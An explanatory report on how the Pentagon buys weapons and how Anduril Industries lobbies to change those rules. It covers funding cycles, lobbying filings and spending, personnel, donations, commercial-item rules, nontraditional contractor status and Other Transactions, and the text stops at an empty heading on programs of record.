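# Anduril Industries' lobbying and advocacy on Pentagon acquisition reform

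## How the Pentagon buys weapons and why Anduril wants that changed

Anduril Industries is an American arms company founded in 2017 by Palmer Luckey, Trae Stephens, Brian Schimpf and others. It sells drones, sensors, missiles and command software to the US military and its allies. All its products run on Lattice, software that merges data from many sensors into one live picture and lets unmanned machines act on it with little human steering. In March 2026 Anduril won what was then its largest contract, an Army deal worth up to $20 billion over ten years, according to Fortune (2026).

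Anduril also campaigns to change how the US Department of Defense buys weapons. (This report calls the department "the Pentagon" because the administration has also used the name Department of War since September 2025.) Anduril's executives want more purchases on commercial terms, more agreements outside the standard contracting rules, and a more reliable path to long-term funding for new suppliers. Much of their complaint is about how long the buying process takes.

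### From requirement to production

A new weapon begins when officers in one of the services write requirements for it, often specifying range, weight and payload, and senior boards review them. The Congressional Research Service, which does research for members of Congress, treats identifying the need as one of three steps, along with setting a budget and acquiring the weapon. For about twenty years, the review ran through a joint system called JCIDS. The Pentagon ordered that system closed in August 2025, but the services still write requirements.

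The Pentagon must then fund the weapon through a yearly budget cycle called Planning, Programming, Budgeting and Execution (PPBE), which Defense Secretary Robert McNamara introduced in 1961 as PPBS. Most new ideas take about two years to get from proposal to usable funds, according to rebuilding.tech's *Streamlining Defense Procurement to Bridge the Valley of Death*. A 2003 Pentagon guide quoted by Acquisition Talk, a blog on defense purchasing, gives the same lead time. If an officer decides in December 2026 that her unit needs a new drone, the budget that goes to Congress in early 2027 is already almost final. She has to aim for the next one, whose money arrives on October 1, 2028 at the earliest.

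Congress then passes the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets policy and authorizes programs, and a separate appropriations act, which supplies the money. According to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, Congress has passed defense appropriations on time only once in 17 years. When they are late, it passes continuing resolutions, which roughly carry the previous year's spending forward and generally forbid new programs, so the officer's drone may wait some months more. Agencies under such a resolution do not know when their full funding will come, according to *Defense Budget* (2026) from GAO, Congress's auditors.

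Only then can the Pentagon sign a contract for the weapon. The contractor designs and builds test articles, which engineers test and soldiers try under something like field conditions. Production follows, but for major programs the law bars full-rate production until an independent Pentagon test office has reported on those trials.

A weapon that gets through all this is normally a program of record, meaning that it has its own approved place in the defense budget over several years. The idea goes back to Robert McNamara, who became defense secretary in 1961. A speaker in Acquisition Talk's *Transcripts* (2020) explains that before then, the Army's money went to organizations with a general mission, such as the ordnance department or the signal corps. Afterwards the Pentagon budgeted for whole programs across their lives. This gives suppliers security, because a program with a budget line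 tends to keep it the next year. *Pathways to Defense Budget Reform* (Lofgren, 2022) argues that it also slows the adoption of new technology, because managers have to keep to a baseline set years earlier.

New defense companies can struggle to get from a successful prototype to production. If a start-up's prototype flies well in a spring exercise, the research money that paid for it cannot be used to buy a thousand copies. Procurement money can, but nobody requested any two years earlier because the prototype didn't exist yet. People in the industry call this gap the valley of death. In *Statement of Brian Schimpf* (2023), Schimpf, Anduril's chief executive, told a House subcommittee that Congress had largely solved the "front door" problem and that it had never been easier to get research or prototype funds. The remaining problem, he said, was moving from prototype to production.

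In November 2025, the Pentagon announced a reform that puts speed ahead of cost and performance. The Stanford Gordian Knot Center's *The Department of War Just Shot the Accountants and Opted for Speed* overstates the change by describing it as the end of McNamara's budget system. Congress still appropriates by the year, and a month after the announcement Anduril's own head of government relations was telling readers to watch the next two budgets for proof that the reform was real. Earlier reforms have often failed to last, as AEI's *Durable Defense* (2026) recounts.

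### Who pays for development

Large established suppliers, or prime contractors, have usually developed new weapons on cost-plus contracts, under which the government pays the company's costs plus a fee. This makes sense for new weapons because no one can quote a reliable price for something that hasn't been built, but it also means that a company that overspends gets its money back. Under a fixed-price contract, the company keeps any savings and must cover any overruns itself.

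Anduril's founders wanted to develop products in-house and sell them off the shelf, an idea that Luckey and Stephens had discussed for several years before 2017, according to Arena's *Trae Stephens on Rebuilding the American Arsenal*. Investors pay for development, and the Pentagon buys the finished product at a set price. If the product fails, taxpayers lose little or nothing.

This model makes the two-year wait expensive. Suppose Company A spends $100 million developing a drone on a cost-plus contract. The government reimburses its costs as they arise and adds an 8 percent fee, so A earns $8 million. If the budget takes two years to arrive, A starts two years later and has little money at risk while it waits. Company B first spends $100 million of its investors' money on development, then offers 1,000 finished drones at $200,000 more than each costs to build. If the Pentagon buys them at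 once, B earns $200 million above its production costs, or $100 million after recovering its investment.

Suppose B has to wait two years for the order. Its investors expect 15 percent a year, so they now expect $132 million back on the original $100 million. Keeping the engineers and the assembly line together costs $20 million a year, or $43 million over two years with the investors' return on the first year's payment. B's total cost is now about $175 million, which cuts its gain from $100 million to $25 million. A third year of waiting turns that gain into a loss of about $22 million. If the order never comes, B will have spent $140 million in the first two years on a drone with no buyer.

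A company that funds its own research has to charge more than one whose research the government funds, to make the risk worthwhile. Anduril's executives see the Pentagon's resistance to this as a cultural problem. In an interview excerpted in Acquisition Talk's *The Trojan Horse* (2022), Trae Stephens, the company's chairman, spoke of "almost a moral aversion to paying software margins." Anduril responded by putting its software inside hardware, which officials find easier to buy. Stephens argued in Acquisition Talk's *The next generation of defense primes with Matt Steckman and Trae Stephens* (2023) that the government should pay a low margin when it funds all the research, but that a company that carries the cost and the risk should share in the value it creates.

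Anduril has used public money as well as its own. *How Anduril Is Transforming Defense Technology* (National Association of Manufacturers) reports that the company put $75 million into making rocket motors, alongside $14.3 million of public funds. ASDNews (2026) reported a further $43.7 million under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government pay to expand industrial capacity. In October 2026, Anduril moved further from self-funding with a plan to make submarine parts at a new shipyard near Baltimore, in which the government is to hold a stake of about 40 percent (Williams, 2026, *Anduril wades into traditional shipbuilding arena with major submarine play*).

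### "Rebooting the Arsenal of Democracy"

Anduril set out its case for reform in a 2022 paper that opens with examples of how quickly the country used to build. The Pentagon was finished in 16 months, the Manhattan Project took just over three years, and the 1950s produced five generations of fighter jets. Rodriguez (2022) retraces the argument from there in *Defense contracting is broken. Here's how to fix it*. Before McNamara, several teams would work on the same problem by different methods, and competition made them fast. McNamara cut the duplicate projects and had one contractor build to a detailed specification.

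Acquisition Talk's *Anduril releases mission document* reproduces a passage in which Anduril describes Robert McNamara as a former Ford executive who wanted efficiency and predictability and did not believe the Soviet Union could out-invent the United States. A slow, orderly process does little harm if weapons technology is stable, but Anduril argues that this assumption no longer holds against China.

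In 1993 William Perry, then deputy defense secretary, warned industry leaders of deep budget cuts and urged them to merge. Dozens of firms consolidated into five large ones, and according to the paper, nearly two-thirds of major weapons contracts now have only one bidder. Anduril attributes current failures to long procedures, onerous specifications, low company spending on research, competitions that reward good proposals over good products, and tolerance for programs that keep failing.

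Its proposals follow from that list:

- Create large programs for the most important software, and let software companies lead them as prime contractors.
- Decide competitions by testing working products, always award a meaningful contract at the end, and reopen large programs to rivals often.
- Let vendors keep more rights to their software and data in small programs, give the government more control in large ones, and require common technical standards so that no buyer gets stuck with one supplier.
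- Loosen contracting timelines so that companies can get across the valley of death.
- Make more use of programs that already exist.

The paper's historical argument is weaker than it looks. Its list of fast projects includes the moon landing, but that was NASA's work, and it ran from 1961 to 1969, while McNamara's system was taking hold at the Pentagon. The Manhattan Project relied on cost-plus contracts, and DuPont built its plutonium works for costs plus a fee of one dollar. Urgency and almost unlimited money explain much of the speed in both cases. As Acquisition Talk pointed out at the time, Anduril also blamed McNamara's budget system in the paper without proposing any change to it, such as larger pools of money that a manager could shift between projects.

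### From buying rules to factories

Christian Brose, then Anduril's chief strategy officer, focused on production when he testified before the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party on December 5, 2024 (*Opening Statement of Christian Brose*, 2024). After the Cold War, he argued, planners could not imagine losing weapons in large numbers, so they bought a few superb ones, which he calls "exquisite." Because a new model comes once in a generation, officials load it with every requirement they can think of. Established contractors have no reason to object, since complexity keeps rivals out and cost-plus contracts pass the bill to the government. Slow testing and certification make these problems worse.

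He illustrated the outcome with the fiscal year 2024 budget request, which covered 34 Tomahawk cruise missiles and 118 long-range anti-ship missiles. War games suggested that the United States would run out of critical munitions in less than a week of fighting China. He argued that more money would not fix the shortage because nobody had designed these weapons for mass production. Anduril designs its weapons for mass production from the start. For one Air Force test vehicle, it uses a fuel tank made with a casting process used for large toys and an airframe formed in the kind of heated press used to make fiberglass bathtubs.

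Brose also compared a Tesla, which costs $37,000 to produce, with a cruise missile at $1.35 million. The two are less comparable than he suggested, because Tesla sells thousands of cars a week from a single plant, while the missile's main buyer orders about 500 a year. Small orders alone raise the unit price of any product.

Brose asked for few new rules. He announced Arsenal-1, a factory to produce tens of thousands of drones and weapons a year, and said Anduril would initially invest hundreds of millions of dollars of its own money. He expected governments to "invest alongside us" in later factories. The Baltimore shipyard, which *White House, Anduril announce plans for new ‘software-defined’ shipyard* (Harper, 2026) identifies as Arsenal-2, is therefore consistent with what he told Congress, though it fits poorly with the company's reputation for funding its own projects.

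By June 2026 Brose was Anduril's president, Arsenal-1 had opened in Ohio, and the United States had fought Iran in Operation Epic Fury. *US must learn lessons from Ukraine, innovate faster and cheaper* (Stassis, 2026) reports that Brose made broadly the same case at a Washington Post event as he had in 2024, but with new evidence. In 2024 he had relied on war games and Ukraine's use of American weapons stocks. Now he said that US forces had fired eight to ten years of Tomahawk production in a few weeks, against an enemy far weaker than China.

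He added that the government should not stop buying exquisite weapons "and instead just buy ours." He had similarly told the committee that such weapons were necessary but insufficient. His colleague Megan Milam, who runs government relations, had been more specific in RealClearWire's *Building the Arsenal of Freedom Can No Longer Wait* (2025). She wrote that, at best, 90 percent of munitions spending goes to exquisite weapons and 10 percent to low-cost ones, and she asked for a split of 70 to 30 or even 50 to 50. Unless total spending grows, an even split would cut spending on exquisite weapons by about 44 percent.

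### What the slow steps protect

Most of the rules that Anduril complains about addressed a real problem when officials wrote them. War on the Rocks, a defense policy journal, acknowledged this in an article calling for speed and flexibility to take priority over cost control. The fear of waste is old. After the First World War, the public turned against arms makers who had grown rich from it, and tight limits on profit followed. Matt Steckman, then Anduril's chief revenue officer, argued in the 2023 interview that high profits are not predatory where competitors can punish a company that fails to reinvest them, but he conceded that defense has no such competition. Until it does, if the Pentagon pays profit margins typical of software companies, it has only the company's assurance that the money will be reinvested in better weapons.

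More recent evidence on safety came in November 2025, when Reuters reported that Anduril's Altius drones had crashed twice in Air Force tests, and the Wall Street Journal reported that more than a dozen drone boats running Lattice had shut down during an exercise in May. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* summarizes both reports. Anduril answered that it fails "a lot", on purpose, across thousands of tests a year. In a statement quoted at length in Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, the company said that engineers fixed the faults within days or weeks, and that an 85 percent solution now is better than a perfect one that comes too late.

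That is a fair account of engineering, but several of these faults surfaced at government tests and reviews, which are meant to catch them. Defense Tech Signals' *The Arsenal Isn't Ready Yet* argues that failed tests become a problem when a company is already marketing its products as ready for battle. Brose told Congress that Anduril could take a prototype quickly into large-scale production and keep changing it as if it were still in development. The Pentagon did something similar with the F-35 fighter, ordering jets years before flight testing ended, and then paid to refit them. Cheap drones with replaceable software should be easier to correct than a manned jet, though a buyer who already owns thousands of them has less leverage over the supplier.

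A paper from Senator Wicker's office lists programs that followed the full peacetime process and still performed badly, including the DDG-1000 destroyer and the Army's Future Combat Systems. It contrasts them with the mine-resistant trucks that the Pentagon rushed to Iraq. The trucks were much simpler to build, but the list still makes it hard to argue that the existing steps reliably prevent waste.

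Anduril would profit from what it proposes. Faster production contracts would shorten the wait that costs a self-funded company most, prime contracts for software firms would go to companies like Anduril, and Milam's new split would move money toward the kind of weapon it makes. This doesn't prove the proposals wrong, and some of them would help smaller start-ups more than Anduril, which raised $2.5 billion in June 2025 and can afford to wait. Anduril's 2022 request that the Pentagon often reopen large programs to rivals now runs against its own interests, because it has since won a ten-year Army deal.

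## How Anduril lobbies: spending, people and channels

Anduril argues for new Pentagon buying rules through in-house lobbyists, outside lobbying firms, and its executives' public writing and testimony. Its employees and founders also give money to politicians. Only part of this leaves a record. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires the company and each firm it hires to report their lobbying every quarter, and election law requires separate reports on donations.

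### What a filing shows

Anduril Industries (2026) reported $460,000 in lobbying expenses for April to June 2026. This is a good-faith estimate, which filers round to the nearest $10,000. The filing also lists the lobbyists, the chambers and agencies they contacted, and the bills and issues they lobbied on, grouped by subject area.

Anduril's filing lists "acquisition policy" among its subjects but does not give the company's position on any of them, so a reader cannot tell which clause of a bill it supported or opposed. Filings also do not divide the money between subjects, so the tracking site congress.wiki splits each sum evenly. For Anduril's spring 2026 report, that would put about $77,000 on each of six areas, and a single line about drones and space systems would get as much as all of defense. Some filings contain even less detail. Shield AI, which makes software that flies drones,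 reported $350,000 for the same quarter and named no issues, according to Legis1, a legislative data service.

The law's definition of lobbying also excludes committee testimony and anything published for the general public, so Brose's testimony to Congress and Anduril's 2022 paper do not count toward the totals. Executives who spend less than a fifth of their time lobbying do not have to register as lobbyists.

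Outside lobbying firms file their own reports, but a company's own total should already include their fees, so adding the two can count the same money twice. Cornerstone Government Affairs (2026) reported $60,000 from Anduril for January to March 2026. For the data company Palantir, the error would be large. Its own reports for the first half of 2026 come to $4.06 million, and the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group, counts more than $2 million in payments to thirteen outside firms over the same six months. Adding these figures would overstate Palantir's spending by about half.

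### Has the spending levelled off?

Anduril spent $1.7 million on lobbying in 2025, compared with $4.4 million for Palantir, $10.6 million for RTX and $11.7 million for Lockheed Martin, according to *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a report for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute.

These totals are probably too low, because they seem to cover only January to September. Palantir's last three quarters of 2025 alone add up to $4.48 million in Legis1's figures, and its four reports for the year total about $6.0 million. Without the $1.61 million for October to December, the total is $4.4 million, which matches the Brennan figure. The timing is also consistent with this, since Toh and Ayoub took their numbers from OpenSecrets on January 22, 2026, and Anduril had signed its fourth-quarter report only on the evening of January 20.

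If Anduril's $1.7 million also covers nine months, and the last quarter was like the others, the company spent about $2.3 million in 2025. Toh and Ayoub note that all four companies spent more in 2024 than in 2025, but the difference may only reflect the missing quarter.

Figures for earlier years are patchier. Hetrick (2022), in *HASC counsel and ex-lobbyist moves to defense startup*, puts lobbying spending at $900,000 for the year before December 2022. The earliest figures come from an anonymous web page, Ithildin's *The $30.5 Billion Startup Rewriting Defense*, and are the least reliable.

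| Period | Lobbying spending | Average per quarter | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | – | $20,000 | Ithildin |
| 2018 | – | $80,000 | Ithildin |
| 2020 | About $570,000 (a third of the 2025 figure) | $140,000 | Toh and Ayoub |
| Year to December 2022 | $900,000 | $225,000 | Hetrick |
| 2024 | More than $1.7 million | More than $425,000 | Toh and Ayoub |
| 2025, probably to September | $1.7 million | $570,000 | Toh and Ayoub |
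| April–June 2026 | $460,000 | $460,000 | Anduril Industries |

Anduril's lobbying spending grew quickly until about 2024 and has probably levelled off since, at around $2 million a year. Its spring 2026 spending was 19 percent below the 2025 quarterly average if the Brennan total covers nine months, and 8 percent above it if the total covers twelve. One quarter is weak evidence, but this was probably not an unusually quiet one, because the armed services committees usually work on the NDAA in spring. Palantir's lobbying spending is still growing. It reached $2.08 million in the second quarter of 2026, 27 percent more than a year earlier.

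### Lobbying as a share of defense revenue

Toh and Ayoub put Anduril's defense revenue at $912 million in fiscal 2025 and Lockheed's at $76 billion. By their figures, Anduril spent about $1.86 on lobbying per $1,000 of defense revenue, roughly twelve times Lockheed's 15 cents. RTX spent 30 cents and Palantir $4.87. If the lobbying totals all omit one quarter of the year, every ratio is too low, but the comparison between companies changes little.

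Lockheed spends about seven times as much on lobbying as Anduril, but Anduril spends more relative to its revenue. This is partly because following the defense bill takes several people, whatever the contractor's size. A young company also lobbies for sales it hopes to make later, which last year's revenue does not include.

The ratio compares Anduril's total lobbying spending, which includes work on border security and exports, with its revenue from defense alone. The revenue figure may also be too low. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* notes that USAspending, the usual public database of federal contracts, omits Other Transactions, which are agreements made outside most standard purchasing rules. If the Brennan data omit them too, Anduril's ratio is overstated. No such ratio can show whether the lobbying worked or how much of it concerned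 purchasing rules.

Anduril's defense revenue grew about 34-fold, from $27 million in 2019 to $912 million in 2025, while its lobbying spending has only tripled or quadrupled since 2020.

### What Anduril lobbies about

The company began with the border. An early outside team, listed in ProPublica's *Lobbying by Anduril Industries*, worked on homeland security spending bills before the fiscal 2020 NDAA appeared among its subjects. Border surveillance towers are still in the filings, alongside a much longer list:

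- **Defense:** drones and other autonomous systems, rocket motors, command software, aircraft, strike weapons, space, maritime systems and acquisition policy.
- **Budget:** the defense, homeland security and energy spending bills, and the 2025 One Big Beautiful Bill Act.
- **Foreign relations:** export controls and arms sales to allies.
- **Intelligence:** the yearly intelligence authorization bill, with many of the same products.

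Most of these entries concern money for things Anduril makes. Acquisition reform is one item among many, and its wording has changed. Anduril Industries' *Lobbying Report* (2025) for the last quarter of 2024 used the phrase "scaling innovation" at the Pentagon. Anduril Industries' *Lobbying Report* (2025) for July to September 2025 used "acquisition policy", while Congress was debating major purchasing provisions for the fiscal 2026 NDAA. The new term is plainer, but it doesn't prove that the lobbyists' requests had changed.

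They also now contact more offices. On defense matters, the 2024 reports list Congress and the Pentagon, and the 2025 reports add the National Security Council and the Office of Management and Budget, which assembles the president's yearly budget request. The budget office is an obvious target for a company whose main complaint is the two-year wait for funds.

### The people

Anduril listed four in-house lobbyists in late 2024, five in late 2025 and six in spring 2026. Megan Milam is on every list. The newest, Maggie Frankel, advised Republican Senator Dave McCormick and worked for the Senate's homeland security committee. Josh Altman was national security adviser to Democratic Senator Jon Ossoff and then led a policy team in the Pentagon office that deals with Congress. Jeff Bozman, who was on the 2024 lists, came from a job as counsel to the House Armed Services Committee.

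Anduril Industries' *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025 lists Altman's past government jobs, but the same column is blank for him two quarters later. A blank entry therefore does not mean that a lobbyist never worked in government. The latest filing alone identifies only one former official on the team, but there are at least two.

The outside firms have more senior former government staff. Cornerstone Government Affairs listed eleven lobbyists for Anduril, ten of whom had held government posts. They include a former staff director of the House Appropriations Committee, a former staff member of the Senate Armed Services Committee, and a former legislative director for Senator Roger Wicker, who now chairs that committee. Another was chief of staff to Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defense spending panel. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Anduril Industries Inc*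 includes a separate registration that lists Will Todd, a former Senate Appropriations staff member, to work on counter-drone and border technology in the fiscal 2024 bills.

Defense contractors commonly hire former congressional staff to lobby for them. Former staff know how committees write their bills and which aide handles which budget line, so a company that needs new budget lines has good reason to hire them. The filings don't record who met whom, so a lobbyist's past job with a senator is at most evidence of access.

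Some of Anduril's best-connected people are not on these lists. Before joining the company, Brose was staff director of the Senate Armed Services Committee and an adviser to Senator John McCain. He knows from that work how the NDAA is written, and his public advocacy doesn't require him to register as a lobbyist.

People have also moved from Anduril into government. In September 2025, the Senate confirmed Michael Obadal, a former senior director at Anduril, as Under Secretary of the Army, a post that oversees the service's business operations and acquisition strategy. According to Toh and Ayoub, he has pledged to recuse himself from most decisions affecting Anduril's finances and to give up his remaining company stock. Senator Elizabeth Warren had written to him about his ethics commitments in May 2025, and he filed an amended ethics agreement in August.

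Obadal's pledge should keep him out of decisions such as the Army's ten-year deal with Anduril. It probably limits him less on general policy, because federal conflict-of-interest rules mostly concern specific contracts and disputes, or matters aimed at a narrow group of companies. An official in his position can usually still help decide how the Army buys from new suppliers, which is much of what Anduril wants changed.

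### Donations

Companies may not give their own money to federal candidates, but they may run a political action committee (PAC) that collects voluntary contributions from employees. Anduril's PAC is small. It raised $80,225 and spent $78,036 over the two years of the 2024 election cycle, according to ProPublica's *Anduril Industries, Inc. Political Action Committee (Anduril Pac)*, which names Milam as treasurer. ProPublica reports that the PAC spent another $27,551 in the first half of 2025. In spring 2026, the company spent about as much on lobbying every 15 days as the PAC had spent in the whole 2024 cycle.

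LittleSis, a database of political and business connections, lists $1,056,561 in personal donations from Palmer Luckey to Trump Victory, a fundraising committee for Donald Trump and the Republican Party. It also lists $450,000 and $300,000 to committees for winning back the House in 2020 and 2022, and $112,100 to Dan Sullivan, a Republican on the Senate Armed Services Committee. Adding up the database's entries would count some money twice, because the same $20,600 appears under both Mitch McConnell and his campaign committee, and joint committees pass money on to other recipients on the list.

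Luckey donates as a private citizen and supported Republicans for reasons that go well beyond weapons purchasing, so his donations do not belong in Anduril's totals. Still, a senator who receives a large check from him knows that he founded Anduril. The company itself hires lobbyists from both parties.

In July 2026, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists found that nine AI companies with Pentagon business had raised their spending on defense lobbying from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade. Between 2022 and 2024, the companies and their employees also increased their donations to the members of Congress who control Pentagon policy by about 60 percent. The Bulletin chose companies that had recent awards from the Pentagon's AI office or large stakes in companies that did, but it didn't list the nine, so the figures may not include Anduril.

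### Allies, investors and factories

Trade groups and coalitions file lobbying reports under their own names, and their totals do not show how much of the work served any one member. In 2023 the Software in Defense Coalition told the Senate Armed Services Committee in a letter that the Pentagon was not making full use of Other Transactions. Anduril holds a similar position, but the Bulletin does not say whether it signed the letter.

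Anduril's investors also lobby and write on their own behalf. Marc Andreessen, an early backer, runs a venture capital firm that promoted Other Transactions in a 2025 blog post. In summer 2026, the Pentagon appointed him to its Defense Policy Board. He and Joe Lonsdale, another early backer, also support Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes candidates who want to slow AI deployment. Anduril's filings do not cover any of these activities. The investors have stakes in many other companies, so not everything they say should be treated as Anduril's advocacy.

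Factories may matter more to Congress than any of these groups. Established contractors have long spread their production across many districts, which gives local members a reason to protect a program. Toh and Ayoub suggest that Anduril may be copying them, with plants in Mississippi and Georgia and plans for Ohio and Rhode Island. Wicker represents Mississippi, and Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the same committee, represents Rhode Island. Both sites also make business sense, because Anduril got its Mississippi rocket-motor plant by buying a company already there, and Rhode Island has a long-established submarine industry. But whatever Anduril's motives, the jobs give both senators a stake in its orders.

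## The purchasing rules Anduril wants: commercial items, Other Transactions and programs of record

The phrase "acquisition policy" in Anduril's lobbying reports could cover hundreds of rules, but three sets matter most to a company that develops weapons with its own money. Commercial-item law determines how much a seller must reveal about its costs. Other Transactions (OTs) let the Pentagon avoid most contracting rules. Program-of-record status gives a product a lasting place in the budget.

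### A $60 million order under the standard rules

Suppose an Army office wants to buy 300 drones at $200,000 each, or $60 million in all, and will sign the deal in December 2026. Each drone costs its maker $150,000 to build.

Under a standard negotiated contract, the contracting officer, who has the legal power to sign, must normally invite competing offers. If several companies bid, competition sets the price and no bidder has to disclose its costs. If the officer expects only one bid, the Truth in Negotiations Act normally requires certified cost or pricing data, which means the bidder discloses figures such as wages and supplier quotes and certifies that they are accurate, complete and current. The statute, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Required Cost or Pricing Data and Certification*, sets the threshold for this requirement at $10 million for contracts signed after June 30, 2026. Inside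 Government Contracts' *The $10 Million TINA Threshold Is Now in Effect* (2026) gives the previous threshold as $2.5 million. A company whose figures prove defective can owe a price reduction with interest.

An officer who sees the $150,000 cost might offer cost plus 12 percent, or $168,000 a drone. The order would then come to $50.4 million, saving the Army $9.6 million. Anduril objects to cost-based pricing because federal cost rules generally don't let a company charge for research it did in earlier years, so a maker that funded its own development would recover little of that money.

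Losing bidders can sue in the Court of Federal Claims or protest to GAO, and a GAO protest usually freezes the contract for up to 100 days. The fiscal 2026 NDAA made protests riskier for the incumbent contractor. Contracting officers may withhold up to 5 percent of its payments while its protest is pending, and it forfeits the money if GAO dismisses the protest as baseless.

### Commercial items

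The Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994 requires agencies to look for commercial products before they pay for custom ones. A product is commercial if it is of a type that people or businesses customarily use for non-governmental purposes, and the seller has sold it or offered it to the public. It remains commercial if it has minor modifications for military use. A product with no civilian buyers can also qualify if the company developed it entirely at private expense and competitively sold substantial quantities to several state, local or foreign governments.

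The contracting officer decides whether a product counts as a commercial item, and the phrase "of a type" in the definition gives the officer wide discretion. In the 1990s the Air Force bought the C-130J, a military transport plane, as a commercial item. The Pentagon's inspector general later found that decision unjustified, and the Air Force moved to a standard contract.

If the officer treats the $60 million order as commercial, the maker does not have to submit certified cost data, even if it is the only bidder. The officer must still determine that the price is fair and reasonable, mainly by looking at what other customers paid. Competition rules and protest rights still apply.

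Anduril's public requests on purchasing rules are general. Stephens wants margins that reward private research, and Brose attacked cost-plus contracts in Congress without asking for any particular rule. Palantir has been more combative. In 2016 it sued the Army under the 1994 law, and its executives say the act "may be the most violated law on the books", according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

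Congress strengthened the preference in the fiscal 2026 NDAA, which became law in December 2025. Section 1822 requires an official to state in writing, before the Pentagon buys a custom product, that market research found no suitable commercial or already developed one, according to Haynes Boone's *Warfighting Procurement Authorization* (2025).

TransDigm, an aircraft parts maker, is the standard example of the risk of buying without cost data. In 2021 the inspector general found that the company had earned at least $20.8 million in excess profit on 105 spare parts. Contracting officers had relied largely on past prices and market comparisons because the rules did not require them to examine costs. TransDigm disputed the finding.

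TransDigm was often the only source of a part that the military had to have, so the case is a poor match for a new drone with several competitors but a better one for later orders. Once units have trained on one company's drones and software, the next order may have only one realistic bidder, and an officer who compares the new price with the previous one will learn little about costs.

### How a large company can be "nontraditional"

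A company can also avoid cost disclosure by qualifying as a nontraditional defense contractor. The U.S. Code defines this as an entity that is not performing a Pentagon contract or subcontract subject to "full coverage" under the Cost Accounting Standards, and has not performed one for at least a year before the Pentagon seeks offers. These standards govern how a contractor assigns its costs to government work.

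The definition of a nontraditional defense contractor (NDC) sets no limit on size, revenue or years in business. The Government Contractor's *A Field Guide To NDC Status* (2026) explains that commercial sales and competitively awarded fixed-price contracts are exempt from the Cost Accounting Standards (CAS), so they never trigger full coverage. Since July 2026, the Pentagon's threshold for full coverage has been $100 million in covered awards, up from $50 million, according to Redstone GCI's *DoD Class Deviation Raises Full CAS and Disclosure Thresholds to $100 Million*.

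A company could therefore sell the Pentagon $3 billion of drones a year and remain nontraditional if every sale was either commercial or both competitive and fixed-price. A single $120 million cost-plus contract would normally end that status until a year after the work finished. No public list shows which of Anduril's contracts carry full coverage, so outsiders can't confirm that it qualifies. Its planned shipyard near Baltimore could put the status at risk, because submarine work is often done under cost-based contracts. But the test applies to each legal entity, so a separately incorporated yard would not affect the rest of the company.

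Nontraditional status became far more valuable in December 2025. Section 1826 of the fiscal 2026 NDAA exempts nontraditional contractors from submitting certified cost data at any contract price, from the rules on which costs the government will pay, and from Pentagon requirements for accounting and purchasing systems. If the maker in the drone example is nontraditional, it no longer owes certified data even on the standard contract. Even before the exemption, officials could apply commercial procedures to such a maker without finding its product commercial. Redstone GCI's *2026 NDAA Expands the Benefits of Being a Non-Traditional Defense Contractor* notes that they have had this option since 2018.

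The exemption reaches well beyond start-ups. *A Field Guide To NDC Status*, written by lawyers who advise contractors, argues that large foreign arms makers qualify permanently because full coverage never applies to them. An official can withdraw the exemption, but only with a written justification and a notice to Congress within 60 days, and the lawyers expect few officials to do so.

The Senate had proposed a second way to qualify as a non-traditional contractor, for any company that charged less than $1.1 million a year of its own research and bidding costs to cost-reimbursement contracts. Washington Technology's *Expanded 'non-traditional' contractor definition dropped from final NDAA* (2025) reports that this would have let large defense technology companies keep the status even as their defense revenue grew into the billions. Negotiators removed the clause but kept the higher accounting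 thresholds, which have some of the same effect.

### Other Transactions

An OT is an agreement whose terms the Pentagon negotiates largely from scratch, including who owns the data and designs. NASA first used OTs in the 1950s. A prototype project usually qualifies by giving a nontraditional contractor a significant role. It can also qualify if all its significant participants are small or nontraditional businesses, or if private parties pay at least a third of the cost.

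OTs used to end with the prototype. The 2016 NDAA let the Pentagon move a successful prototype into production without a new competition if it had chosen the participants competitively and they had completed the project. Lauren Dailey, an official at the Pentagon's new Silicon Valley office, noticed the clause and paired it with an open call known as a commercial solutions opening. In these openings, the Pentagon describes a problem, and companies pitch solutions in short papers and demonstrations.

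In the drone example, the Army might publish such a call, receive twenty pitches and give two companies $5 million each for prototypes. One drone passes its trials, and the Army orders 300 for $60 million. The certified-data statute does not apply, so the company discloses whatever the two sides agree on. A company that did not pitch for the prototype work has no right to bid on the $60 million order.

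Its right to protest is also weak. GAO generally considers only whether an agency was entitled to use an OT at all, and the Bulletin describes the courts' power to review OTs as unclear. Some protests do succeed. In 2018 GAO upheld Oracle's challenge to a cloud-computing OT, partly because the Army had not provided for follow-on production in the prototype agreement.

The Bulletin reports that the Pentagon made about 1,700 OT awards in 2019 and 7,400 in 2024, when they were worth $18 billion. Follow-on production awards grew from $1.2 billion in fiscal 2021 to $2.2 billion in fiscal 2024, about 12 percent of that year's total. Most OT money still pays for research and prototypes, and Schimpf told Congress that this money was the easy part to get.

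In public, Anduril has put less emphasis on OTs themselves than on a faster move to production and a meaningful contract at the end of every competition. Palantir's Shyam Sankar was more direct, telling a Senate subcommittee in 2023 that the Pentagon should become more comfortable using OTs. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had praised them to a House committee in 2018. Section 1823 of the fiscal 2026 NDAA now extends the OT shortcut to production to ordinary contracts. A company that wins a commercial solutions opening can receive a follow-on production contract, which officials may award without competition if they justify doing so in writing.

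Frank Kendall, who ran Pentagon purchasing under President Obama and encouraged Other Transactions (OTs) in some cases, calls them the perfect way to facilitate sweetheart deals. He warns of corruption and of loosely written agreements that make it "very hard to hold the contractor accountable for their performance." The main defense of OTs is that officials choose among working products instead of written proposals, as Anduril recommended in 2022. That argument is stronger when several companies build prototypes than when only one does.

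The Pentagon lacks the data to settle the argument. Its inspector general found in 2021 and 2022 that the department did not know how many OTs it had, what they were worth or which had reached production. GAO again found the data inadequate in September 2025, according to the Bulletin. Officials send Congress a list of OTs every year but do not publish it. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate how often prototypes reach production, or whether OT prices are higher than contract prices.

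### Programs of record

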